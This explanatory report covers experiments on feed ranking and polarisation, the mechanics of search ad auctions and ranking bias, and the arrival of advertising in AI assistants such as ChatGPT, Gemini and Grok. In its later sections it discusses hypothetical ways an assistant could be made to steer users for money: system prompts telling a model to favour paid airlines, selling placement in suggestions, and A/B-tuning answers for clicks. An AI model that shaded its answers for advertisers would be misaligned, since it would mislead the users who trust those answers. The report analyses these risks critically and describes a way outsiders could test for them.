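| Add News | Inserted news on topics matched to the user from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum | 1,444 |

Across the five, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a feeling thermometer, about as much as it has typically widened in two and a half years in the United States. Part of the narrowing came from people rating their own party less warmly, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

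All five estimated effects were reductions in polarisation, but only two were individually statistically significant. Add News lowered the index by 0.044 SD, and the combination of promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones lowered it by 0.042 SD. Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect, though the data are not enough to conclude that it worked less well than the combination.

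Active time fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose slightly on X, except under the Diverse Approval ranking, which significantly reduced time on X. The increases on X suggest that its own ranking was not the best possible one for holding people's attention, since the rankings that produced them were designed for a different purpose.

Users' reports of good experiences on the platforms fell slightly, by 0.038 SD, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. Stray and colleagues detected no effect on wellbeing, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. People did not know more about the news either, even after the ranking had added news to their feeds for months.

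Survey responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, in January 2025. On the characteristics the researchers compared, people who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed, but they may have reacted differently to the altered feeds. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so it did not change what participants read on their phones.

### How the null and positive results fit together

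Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating "the algorithm" as one thing that is either on or off. Switching Facebook and Instagram feeds to chronological order reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content. If those changes push attitudes in opposite directions, their effects could partly cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by moving only hostile posts.

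That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources also reduced uncivil language and still found no effect. The size of the change may matter. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded posts by a third, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths of the posts they considered most hostile.

What participants were used to also matters. Both Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues took ranking away from people who were used to it, and neither detected a political effect. The shift in political views appeared only among people for whom ranking was new, or at least newly restored.

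Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving a platform also removes followed accounts, which might explain why deactivation experiments sometimes have political effects. A 2018 experiment found that leaving Facebook reduced polarisation. Another found fewer self-reported net votes for Trump in 2020, although that result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. However, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, cite another deactivation experiment in which hostility towards other groups increased.

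Some outcomes change more easily than others. In the X experiment, seven weeks of ranking changed opinions about a war and a set of criminal investigations, both in the news at the time, but did not change feelings about the two parties, which many Americans had settled long ago. A researcher who measured only affective polarisation would have reported that X's ranking had no political effect.

The length of the experiments does not readily explain why their results differ. Effects on feelings towards the parties appeared after one week in one experiment and over several months in another, but not after three months in the Meta study. The effect sizes are also hard to compare, because the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' study is a change in warmth towards the opposing party, while the 1.5 points in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is a change in the gap between feelings towards the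 two parties.

Some effects may be too small for most studies to detect. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 35,000 people to detect an effect of 0.03 SD reliably. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers, as these teams did, reduces the number needed, but an effect that small is still easy to miss. A null result in a large study rules out large effects on the people in it, but it is weaker evidence against an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found.

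Overall, the evidence suggests that a feed's content can slightly shift people's feelings and some of their opinions, and that removing ranking from long-standing users' feeds does little to change their politics within a few months. It does not show how much engagement ranking has contributed to today's polarisation.

### What changing one person's feed cannot reveal

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while millions of others kept their usual feeds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that this design cannot measure how ranking affects a society. They compare it with testing whether high demand causes blackouts by overloading a few substations in a power grid. The rest of the grid compensates, and the engineer concludes that high demand is harmless. If the engineer overloads enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations left alone for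 comparison, so the two groups again look the same.

Effects pass between users in a similar way. Someone with a chronological feed still reads posts that friends found in their ranked feeds and shared. This makes the treated group more like the control group and shrinks the measured difference. Assigning whole networks of friends and relatives to the same feed would remedy this, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no experiment that had done so.

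Ranking also affects what people post. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few hundred users can't capture this effect, because a politician with a million followers gains nothing by becoming more polite for those few hundred. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, the reward for outrage would change, and people might write different posts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research that measured a 23% rise in incivility among US politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval that uncivil tweets received. Milli and colleagues make the same point about the Meta study, which did not test whether ranking shapes attitudes by changing what people post.

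Stray and colleagues expect such indirect effects to strengthen their result, since less polarised users share less polarising posts and creators would have a reason to write more constructively. That is plausible, but if a ranking promoted compassionate language across a whole platform, people might become more compassionate or might just write posts that sound compassionate.

Removing something also does not necessarily undo its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would remain about as fluent as before, but nobody would conclude that the app had taught them nothing. If this argument is right, we would expect the asymmetry seen on X.

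None of this shows that ranking harms a society. People can appeal to complexity to explain away any result, whether null, reassuring or alarming. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore want researchers to combine experiments with observational studies and models of how behaviour spreads. Some observational studies have linked the spread of internet access and social media to more polarisation and hate crime, but they also rest on assumptions, for instance that faster internet changed people's politics only through social media.

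Pisani and colleagues, for example, simulated Italian Twitter with a chronological feed for every user. In every month they simulated, users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different political camps overlapped more. An experiment that surveys individuals could not have detected the greater overlap, because it is a property of the whole network. But the simulation takes the posts of politicians and news outlets as given, so it leaves out any change in what they would choose to write.

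## What do paid placement and ranking do in search?

Search engines were selling positions in their results by the late 1990s, and Google's founders objected to the practice before their own engine carried any advertisements. Brin and Page (1998) presented Google as a Stanford University prototype in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

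In Brin and Page's prototype search engine, the first result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. It ranked first because the links between web pages marked it as important. Brin and Page thought a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying such a result to its advertisers.

The search engine OpenText reportedly sold the top result for particular queries, which caused an uproar, and it soon ceased to be a serious competitor. A search engine might also bias its results more subtly, by slightly raising the scores of friendly companies and slightly lowering those of their competitors. Brin and Page expected the market to tolerate this subtler bias, which would be very hard to detect.

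They also suspected that advertising gives an engine a reason to leave its organic results poor. One major engine did not return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive advertisement for that search. A better engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), Blake, Nosko and Tadelis measured how little such an advertisement adds when the organic results work. When eBay stopped advertising on searches for its own name, free links recovered 99.5% of the lost clicks.

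### How an advertiser wins a slot

Google began selling advertisements in slots separate from the organic ranking. Most searches show no advertisements, because they give no sign that the person wants to buy something. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in its antitrust case against Google, describes text advertisements, which resemble organic links, as the main format. Advertisers buy them by bidding on keywords in people's queries.

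A search for "cheap flight Lisbon" therefore starts an ad auction, an automatic sale that decides which advertisement appears and at what price. Advertisers pay only when somebody clicks, so a high bid is worth little to the engine if nobody clicks the advertisement. The engine instead ranks advertisements by what it expects to earn each time it shows them:

score = bid per click × predicted click rate

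Suppose airline A bids $4 a click and the engine predicts that 2% of searchers will click its advertisement. Airline B bids $2, with a predicted click rate of 5%. A scores 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 and B scores 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, so B wins despite bidding half as much. B then pays the lowest price per click that keeps it ahead of A, which is 0.08 ÷ 0.05 = $1.60. Google's actual score also uses other factors, such as the quality of the page the advertisement links to, but the principle is the same.

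The rule partly aligns the engine's interests with its users'. If B wrote a more relevant advertisement and its predicted click rate rose to 8%, B's price would fall to $1 a click. Advertisers therefore pay less when their advertisements are useful to the people who see them, and have to bid a great deal to show irrelevant ones.

A could still take the slot back by bidding more than $5, even though 98 out of 100 searchers would ignore its advertisement. An airline that makes more profit on each ticket can afford such a bid more easily, so the auction can favour the seller with the bigger mark-up. A click also doesn't mean that the traveller gained anything. An advertisement that promises a $49 fare and reveals the baggage fee at the checkout may attract plenty of clicks. And if the cheapest airline doesn't advertise, it cannot win the slot.

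### What position does by itself

People click more on results at the top of a page, but search engines also put the most relevant results there. Separating the effect of position from that of relevance requires shuffling the results. Between November 2012 and June 2013, the travel site Expedia showed some of its customers hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 hotel searches from that period, about a third of which had randomly ordered results.

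Shoppers who saw a random list clicked on hotels in the first five positions 6.2 percentage points more often than on hotels from position 21 down. This is a large difference, since they clicked on the average hotel only about 4.4% of the time. The advantage fell to 2.7 points for positions six to ten and 0.8 points for positions 16 to 20.

Once a shopper had clicked on a hotel, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. About 6.7% of clicks on the random lists led to a booking, and the estimated difference between the top and bottom groups was 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of a little over half a point either way. Hotels near the top sold more rooms overall, but only because more people looked at them. On Expedia's normal lists, hotels near the top also sold better per click, but this was due to their relevance and would have looked like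 an effect of position without the random lists for comparison.

Ursu used Expedia's advertisements to work out why position matters. The site often reserved positions 5, 11, 17 and 23 for discounted offers from unnamed hotels. Each offer pushed the next hotel down a line without changing its rank among the ordinary results, and people were less likely to click on a hotel that had been pushed down. Ursu concluded that shoppers stop early because looking further takes effort, not because they take a high position as a sign of quality. An advertisement may therefore reduce clicks on the organic results beneath it just by taking up space. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates the average effect of position at $1.92, less than earlier studies had estimated without randomly ordered lists.

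The data leave out everyone who saw a list and clicked on nothing, and Expedia included a disproportionate number of searches that ended in a booking. The shuffled hotels also had no label saying their positions were paid for, and such a label might have weakened the effect. Perhaps most important, a hotel's own page shows its price, pictures and reviews, so a shopper who clicks on a poor hotel because it ranked high can find out that it is poor before paying, which isn't possible in many searches.

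Ranking that is better for shoppers can also benefit the site. In a simulation, Ursu reordered the hotels by their estimated value to shoppers, which almost doubled shoppers' benefit from the site and raised bookings by at least 2.55%. However, a site that earns a percentage of each booking also has a reason to rank expensive hotels higher, unless cheaper ones would sell enough extra rooms to make up the difference.

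### Rankings and undecided voters

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether the order of search results could change votes. They ran five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. Three were laboratory experiments in San Diego with 102 people each, one was online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states, and one was with 2,150 voters in India during the 2014 national election.

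Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, said whom they would vote for, and then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine called Kadoodle. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but the order differed by group, so the experiment tested only the effect of placement. One group saw pages favouring one candidate first, another saw pages favouring the opponent first, and a control group saw a mixed order.

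Support for the candidate the ranking favoured rose by 37% to 63% in the San Diego experiments, by 37% in the national one and by about 10% in India. These increases are relative to the candidate's earlier support, so a rise from 100 backers to 137 in a group of 200 counts as 37%, although only 18.5% of the group switched to the candidate. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same research programme, describes the result as a shift in the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters", which makes it sound much larger. The 80% figure also comes from particular demographic groups.

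*Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, a close replication, notes that only 8.6% of participants in the earlier national experiment recognised the bias in the search results, and that these people shifted even further than the rest. They may have taken a one-sided list as evidence that one candidate was better.

A follow-up experiment, reported in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, suggests that biased lists put people off one candidate without winning them over to the other. Among 208 people who used a biased list of the usual kind, the average impression of the favoured candidate barely moved, from 7.10 to 6.90, while that of the opponent fell from 7.07 to 4.42. Another 213 people also saw a box above the results with a direct answer biased the same way. They opened fewer pages (3.35 on average, against 4.25) and their votes shifted slightly more (48.7%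 against 44.1%), though the difference in votes could be due to chance.

The original experiments have serious limits as a guide to elections. Participants used an unfamiliar search engine and could not consult news, friends or other engines during the search. The four American experiments used the candidates from Australia's 2010 election, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, whom most participants knew little or nothing about. The effect was much smaller on Indian voters, who had lived through months of a real campaign. Epstein and Robertson also measured preferences minutes after the search, whereas a voter has days or weeks to encounter other information.

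Epstein's team has replied to part of this in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, arguing that a candidate's opponents cannot counteract bias in an algorithm that a dominant company controls, and that repeated exposure to similar bias increases the shift. This is a fair point about what a company could do, but it is not evidence that any search engine has done it. Much of the supporting research also comes from one programme, whose researchers describe *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* as the thirteenth study in their series.

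The voting and hotel results are more compatible than they first seem, because order determined what people opened in both cases. A hotel's page lets shoppers judge the hotel, but a page attacking a politician gives readers one side of an argument, and the other side may be on a page they never reach. The two lines of research give different explanations for why people stay near the top. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* attributes it to habit, since people learn to trust the first result when it is nearly always right for simple factual questions. Ursu's test suggests the reason is effort, but it covers only people choosing hotels.

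### Whether people can tell which results are paid for

Advertising labels should let people discount a paid position if they notice the labels. In *Users' Understanding of Search Engine Advertisements* (2017), Dirk Lewandowski tested 1,000 people representative of German internet users. They had to mark the advertisements and the organic results on screenshots of Google pages, and only 1.3% marked every area correctly. The test was strict, because missing one area on one screenshot counted as a failure. But 42% also said they did not know either that companies could pay Google for a better listing or how to tell the two kinds of result apart. In an accompanying experiment, people who could not recognise advertisements chose them about twice as often as people who could. Inexperience with search might explain both why people failed to recognise advertisements and why they chose them.

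In June 2013, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, wrote to search companies to update guidance from 2002. They said advertisements had become harder to distinguish from unpaid results, especially advertisements placed directly above those results, and cited a survey in which nearly half of searchers did not recognise these top advertisements as distinct. The staff asked for clearer shading or borders and for unambiguous labels close to the advertisements. They added that services that read results aloud should announce which ones are paid.

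In 2013 and 2014, Google replaced the tinted background behind its advertisements with a small yellow "Ad" label beside each one. The label turned green in 2016. In January 2020, Google changed it to plain black text on desktop pages and added small site icons in the same place beside organic results. After people complained that advertisements and organic results looked alike, Google withdrew the icons for further testing. It adopted the clearer word "Sponsored" in 2022, and in 2025 it grouped text advertisements under a single heading with a button to hide them.

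People who miss an advertising label do not always make a worse choice as a result. Navdeep Sahni and Harikesh Nair varied how clearly a restaurant-search app disclosed its advertisements to more than 200,000 users (*Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, 2020). They found little evidence that weak labels tricked people into buying. Users who tapped an advertisement generally kept comparing restaurants before choosing one, much as Expedia's customers judged a hotel after opening its page.

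### Whether advertisements put users off

Sahni and Charles Zhang randomly assigned 3.3 million US users of a search engine to see either its usual advertisements or less prominent ones (*Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, 2024). People who saw the usual advertisements used the engine more, which suggests that the advertisements did not mostly get in their way.

Sahni and Zhang's explanation is that advertisers have information the ranking software lacks. A new business has few links and little history of clicks, so it may rank low however good it is. An advertisement lets it reach people anyway. This is good evidence against the idea that sponsored placement always makes users worse off.

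Sahni and Zhang's experiment compared two nearby levels of advertising, so it cannot show that people would welcome even more. It also used people's activity as a sign of benefit, an inference that Kleinberg and colleagues question. The experiment varied the advertisements but not the quality of the organic ranking, so its result is compatible with Brin and Page's complaint about the airline. If advertisements are valuable because they fill gaps in the organic results, an engine that sells them has less reason to close those gaps.

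### What Google could change without anyone noticing

On 5 August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that accompany it. He did not find a monopoly in search advertising as a whole. AdExchanger's *Noteworthy Nuggets From The 286 Page Search Antitrust Ruling Against Google* quotes his conclusion that Google had raised ad prices through "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks to its ad auctions", without fear of losing advertisers.

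One of these adjustments, which Google called squashing, raised the runner-up's predicted click rate. Suppose the engine treated A's rate as 2.25% instead of 2%. A's score would rise to 0.09, and B would still win but would pay $1.80 a click instead of $1.60. The traveller would see the same page, and B would have no way of knowing that squashing had raised its bill by an eighth. In another adjustment, Google sometimes swapped the two leading advertisements at random when their scores were similar. This changed the page and pushed advertisers to bid enough to keep their scores well above their rivals'.

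Slides in the US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* also quote findings that Google had given advertisers less information about the searches that triggered their ads and had stopped letting them opt out of keyword matching. Keyword matching shows an ad for searches beyond the exact words the advertiser chose.

Advertisers are professional buyers who track what each click costs them. A person who runs a single search has far less information, and would be very unlikely to detect the small bonus for friendly companies that Brin and Page imagined. Mehta also cited a 2020 internal Google study indicating that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. His findings concerned the price and quality of Google's products, and he did not find that Google had sold places in its organic results.

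Google has been the largest buyer of placement in search. In 2021 it paid browser companies, phone makers and mobile networks $26.3 billion to be the default search engine, according to court findings cited by the US Department of Justice. People can change the default, but they rarely do, and many don't know the setting exists. Writing for Google in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) counters that people use Google because they want to, and that Apple and Mozilla testified that they chose it for its quality.

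The court's final judgment, entered on 5 December 2025, bars Google from exclusive distribution contracts and requires it to share some search data with competitors. Google can keep Chrome and can still pay Apple to offer its search engine. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google had not yet had to hand over any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified.

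Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling, while the government and a group of states want a ban on payments for distribution. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, but the court had not set a date when the government filed its brief on 21 October. The government argues the matter is urgent because AI products could break Google's hold on search, and Google could use its monopoly profits to stop them. Meanwhile, Google has begun placing search advertisements in its own AI-written answers.

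## Where do advertisements appear in AI assistants, and are answers kept apart from them?

Google has extended its long-standing advertising business into AI-written answers. OpenAI had no advertising business at the start of 2026, but by 31 August its advertisements in ChatGPT were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI has promised throughout that the advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

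### ChatGPT from January to October 2026

OpenAI published its advertising principles on 16 January under the name of Fidji Simo, its head of applications. Simo had earlier launched advertisements in Facebook's feed, according to Growl's blog. OpenAI planned to show advertisements to adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not on its more expensive plans. It began testing them in the United States on 9 February. PPC Land reports that OpenAI charged $60 per thousand views and asked each advertiser to commit at least $200,000.

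OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a help page for advertisers, describes the standard advertisement in ChatGPT as a labelled card below the reply, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a description, a picture and a link. OpenAI does not place advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, or in accounts that it believes belong to people under 18. People on the free plan can switch advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation, according to *Ads in ChatGPT*, the equivalent page for users.

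In May the company opened Ads Manager, a self-service tool, to small businesses. In August it launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and then announced an expansion to 31 European countries in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026). The $1 billion figure, from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), is a run rate, which projects the recent pace of income over a year. OpenAI said at the time that tens of thousands of advertisers were using the platform. By October the programme had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

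Advertising is still a small business for a service of ChatGPT's size. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so its annualised advertising revenue was about a dollar per user, including the many who saw no advertisements. OpenAI has suggested that this could reach $100 billion a year by 2030. *Again, What About the AI Ads?* (Battelle, 2026) finds that target hard to reconcile with the company's shift towards paid tools for office work. An OpenAI marketing executive said that 20% of users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. To increase advertising revenue a hundredfold, OpenAI would need far more advertising space, or far more valuable space.

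In October, OpenAI introduced picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear when the image is finished, as announced in its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). It has also tested putting several advertisers in one placement, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format* reports job listings for engineers to build video, "native", conversational and interactive formats.

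The ad format that differs most from a card below the reply is the Sponsored Agent, which OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* and began testing with selected US advertisers in September. A person who clicks an advertisement can start a labelled conversation with a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser, without leaving ChatGPT. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, quotes OpenAI's assurance that this conversation is separate from the user's original one and distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers. A traveller could, for example, ask a hotel's agent whether the rooms suit a small child. The agent's answers would themselves be advertising, though labelled as such, and OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's own answers does not cover them.

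### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google puts advertisements in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many search pages, and in AI Mode, a version of search that takes follow-up questions. For AI Overviews, it selects them using both the query and the generated answer, according to Google documentation cited in *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). In October Google extended AI Mode advertisements to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Australia. It also began showing them after follow-up questions in the United States and promised to label them clearly (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*).

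Google has a financial reason to move quickly on advertising in AI Mode. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* that growth in Google's search revenue slowed for a second consecutive quarter in the autumn, and that the company gave AI Mode's lower earnings as one reason.

Google's separate chatbot, Gemini, has so far had no advertisements. In January Google said it had no current plans for any, two days before OpenAI announced its own (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). By late October the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). In December a job listing showed that Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to develop advertisements for the app that would draw on several messages to predict what a person might buy. Google then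 made the job title less explicit but left the description unchanged (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*).

Microsoft sells advertisements designed for its assistant, Copilot, and attributes their higher relevance to the richer signals in whole conversations. Meta's approach doesn't require advertisements in the chat. Since December 2025, it has used people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the advertisements they see on its other services. A traveller who asks Meta's assistant about Lisbon may get an answer unaffected by advertising and then see hotel advertisements on Instagram. Even if Meta promised to keep answers independent of advertising and kept that promise, it would still gain whenever the assistant got people to reveal more about themselves.

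### Amazon, xAI, Perplexity and Anthropic

Amazon told advertisers in 2024 that their sponsored products could appear in Rufus, its shopping assistant, and that Rufus might write accompanying text based on the conversation. This places advertising much closer to the answer than OpenAI's card does, although Rufus users know they are using a shop's assistant. Elon Musk went further in August 2025 with a plan that OpenAI's promise rules out. He told advertisers that companies would be able to pay to appear in the suggestions of Grok, the assistant made by his company xAI.

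Perplexity, an AI search company, started selling sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024, but the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that it was abandoning advertising because advertisements could make users doubt its answers. The same month, Anthropic pledged that its assistant, Claude, would carry no advertisements. The pledge ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on replies and product placements that users hadn't asked for.

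### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

In October, OpenAI described the advertising system in *Rethinking the ad stack around a new user journey*, which EconoTimes summarises. Suppose a traveller asks for a quiet hotel in Lisbon and mentions a small child.

The advertising system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It uses these to search an index built for quickly finding advertisements with similar embeddings, and collects a pool of possible matches. Advertisers can influence the matching with "context hints", which describe conversations where their products might be relevant, but the hints don't guarantee that an advertisement will appear.

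A language model with extra training for this task then interprets the chat and picks candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, writes that the model works out what a person intends over several turns, which a keyword could not capture. Other software checks each candidate for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, applies the advertiser's targeting and budget, and removes duplicates.

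An auction, rather than the model, chooses the advertisement. As in search, the auction weighs bids by relevance and sets the winner's price according to the competition. A final check can block an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late. If the advertisement passes, it appears as a card below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

OpenAI runs all of this on services, models and code separate from those that write the answers, so a fault in the advertising system doesn't delay the reply. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the advertisement a person has been shown. Someone who wants to ask it about the pushchair has to choose "Ask ChatGPT" from a menu on the card, and OpenAI says the advertiser has no influence over the response.

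### What the separation rules out

If this description is accurate, an advertiser such as an airline can't pay to have ChatGPT name it, and the model can't tailor a recommendation to an ad card it doesn't know about. That rules out Musk's proposal for Grok and the arrangement that Wu and colleagues tested, in which the system prompt told the model to favour certain airlines. The separation matters a good deal because these would be the easiest ways to sell influence over an answer.

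In December 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had discussed advertisements "within or alongside" responses, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI discusses an ad-driven strategy centered on ChatGPT scale and media partnerships*. A month later the company committed to placing them alongside responses rather than within them.

The advertising system uses the conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, to choose which advertisements to show. Nothing from the advertising system feeds into the replies during the conversation, but people see the advertisement in the context of the reply.

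### What it leaves open

The setting matters more now that OpenAI is usually paid for results. At launch it charged $60 per thousand views, so it earned six cents each time an advertisement appeared, whatever the user did next. By August most campaigns were billed per click or aimed at outcomes such as purchases. OpenAI now suggests that new advertisers bid $3 to $5 a click at first. At $4 a click, 1.5% of views would have to lead to a click for OpenAI to earn the same six cents per view. Its income therefore depends on how ready people are to act when they reach the end of a reply.

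Suppose one version of ChatGPT tells the traveller that the cheapest flight is fine, and another says that a direct flight is worth paying for with a small child. Either could be good advice, but the second would probably bring more clicks for an airline that sells direct flights. If OpenAI tested both versions on millions of people and kept the one that earned more, it would be steering users for money, even if no advertisement directly influenced an answer and the advertising code stayed separate from the code that produces answers.

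OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent and to put trust and user experience above revenue. These promises govern how managers and researchers make decisions, and the separation of services does not enforce them.

A promise that "ads do not influence the answers" also does not cover sales commissions, because a commission is not an advertisement. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT and charged the seller a fee for each completed purchase. OpenAI said that the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed, but that when several sellers offered the same product, one factor in ranking them was whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. That may be reasonable, since buying without leaving the chat is convenient, but a seller who agreed to pay the fee could still gain a better position in an organic answer.

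Language models also write some of the text next to the answer, including the introduction to each card. OpenAI can also change an advertiser's headline or translate its text to make an advertisement more relevant, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). Users can see from the label that the card is paid for, but not that software may have reworded it to suit them better.

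The policy may also change. The day after launch, Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, pointed out that OpenAI had reserved the right to add "formats, objectives and buying models", and called this a very large loophole. Several of the original terms have since changed.

| | January and February 2026 | By late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order when several advertisements fit | The most relevant first | A combination of factors, including relevance and bids |
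| Audience | Logged-in US adults on the Free and Go plans | Free and Go users in many countries, and some people who are not logged in |
| Topics without advertisements | "Sensitive or regulated topics", such as health | Sensitive topics, such as personal health; some health and finance companies can advertise |
| Information for advertisers | Total views and clicks | Also total purchases and other results on their own sites |
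| Place | Below the answer | Also during image generation and in a sponsored agent's conversation |

OpenAI had presented the February terms as those of a test, so most of these changes break no promise. The current terms still say that OpenAI keeps answers independent of advertising, does not sell conversations and does not optimise for time spent. But the table shows that other terms changed in under nine months, while advertising was still a minor source of income. The promise about answers could also change, because only OpenAI's own policy protects it.

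### What outsiders can check

Anyone can see whether the advertisements are labelled and stay below the replies. Testing whether advertising influences the replies is harder, but users on the free plan can switch advertisements on and off. A researcher could ask ChatGPT for flights to Lisbon a few hundred times with each setting and compare how often it named each airline. A clear difference would suggest that advertising affected the answers while ChatGPT was writing them.

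Finding no difference would prove much less. If OpenAI had trained the model on data that favoured purchases, or had chosen between versions of ChatGPT by how much money they made, the effect would be there with advertisements on or off, even for subscribers who never see them. An outsider would need OpenAI's unpublished records of how it trained the model and chose which version to release to find the effect.

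In a March update to its launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. In August it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". It gave no figures either time. Even favourable figures would show only that people trust the answers, and someone misled by a reply with no visible fault would still trust it.

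Assad Awan, an OpenAI executive, told reporters in May that advertisements "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Taken literally, this is broader than a claim about separate servers, because it also rules out any influence on the model's training. Outsiders are less able to test this than any other part of OpenAI's promise.

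### The argument over incentives

In 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertisements a last resort and described combining them with AI as "uniquely unsettling", as quoted by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. By October 2025, according to Growl, he was saying that Instagram's advertisements had changed his mind. NYU Stern links the reversal to OpenAI's finances, citing internal projections that the company would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that needs income has a reason to view advertising more favourably.

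OpenAI's first argument for advertisements is that they give people who will not or cannot pay more messages and better tools than the company would otherwise offer for free. Most of its billion users are in that group, and running a capable model for them is expensive. OpenAI also argues that advertisements help small firms reach customers who would never have found them. The field experiment by Sahni and Zhang supports that point for search, where advertisements seemed to help new businesses that the ranking had missed.

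OpenAI also argues that it has a commercial interest in honesty. People bring important and personal questions to ChatGPT because they trust it, and the company wants many of them to become subscribers, so steering the answers would risk the whole business for the sake of one part. There is some evidence that this matters to the company. PPC Land reports that Altman paused the development of advertising in December 2025, under an internal "code red", so that staff could work on improving ChatGPT itself.

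This argument is strongest for steering that users would notice. If ChatGPT started praising one airline in every reply, people would complain and could switch to Gemini or Claude. A slight bias across millions of answers is less risky for OpenAI, because no user sees more than a few of them. An internal Google study from 2020 indicated that the company could make search significantly worse without losing revenue, which suggests how little pressure a company without strong competitors can face to maintain quality. Unlike Google in that case, OpenAI has strong competitors, though the biggest of them is also preparing to sell advertisements.

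Anthropic explained its pledge in February by saying that people give an assistant more context than they give a search engine, and often raise sensitive subjects. It said that if a person mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with no advertising income can explore causes such as stress, habits or bedroom conditions, while dependence on advertisers adds a reason to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Anthropic argued that even advertisements kept apart from replies would give the company an incentive to make conversations longer and more frequent, when the most useful one might be short.

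That last point applies at least in part to Anthropic's own business, because a subscription company also wants people to keep coming back. Its pledge costs it less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and developers and has far fewer free users to support. Anthropic did not rule out changing its mind, but said it would be open about its reasons. These points don't refute the argument about incentives, but they do mean that Anthropic's example doesn't show how to give a billion people a good assistant without advertisements.

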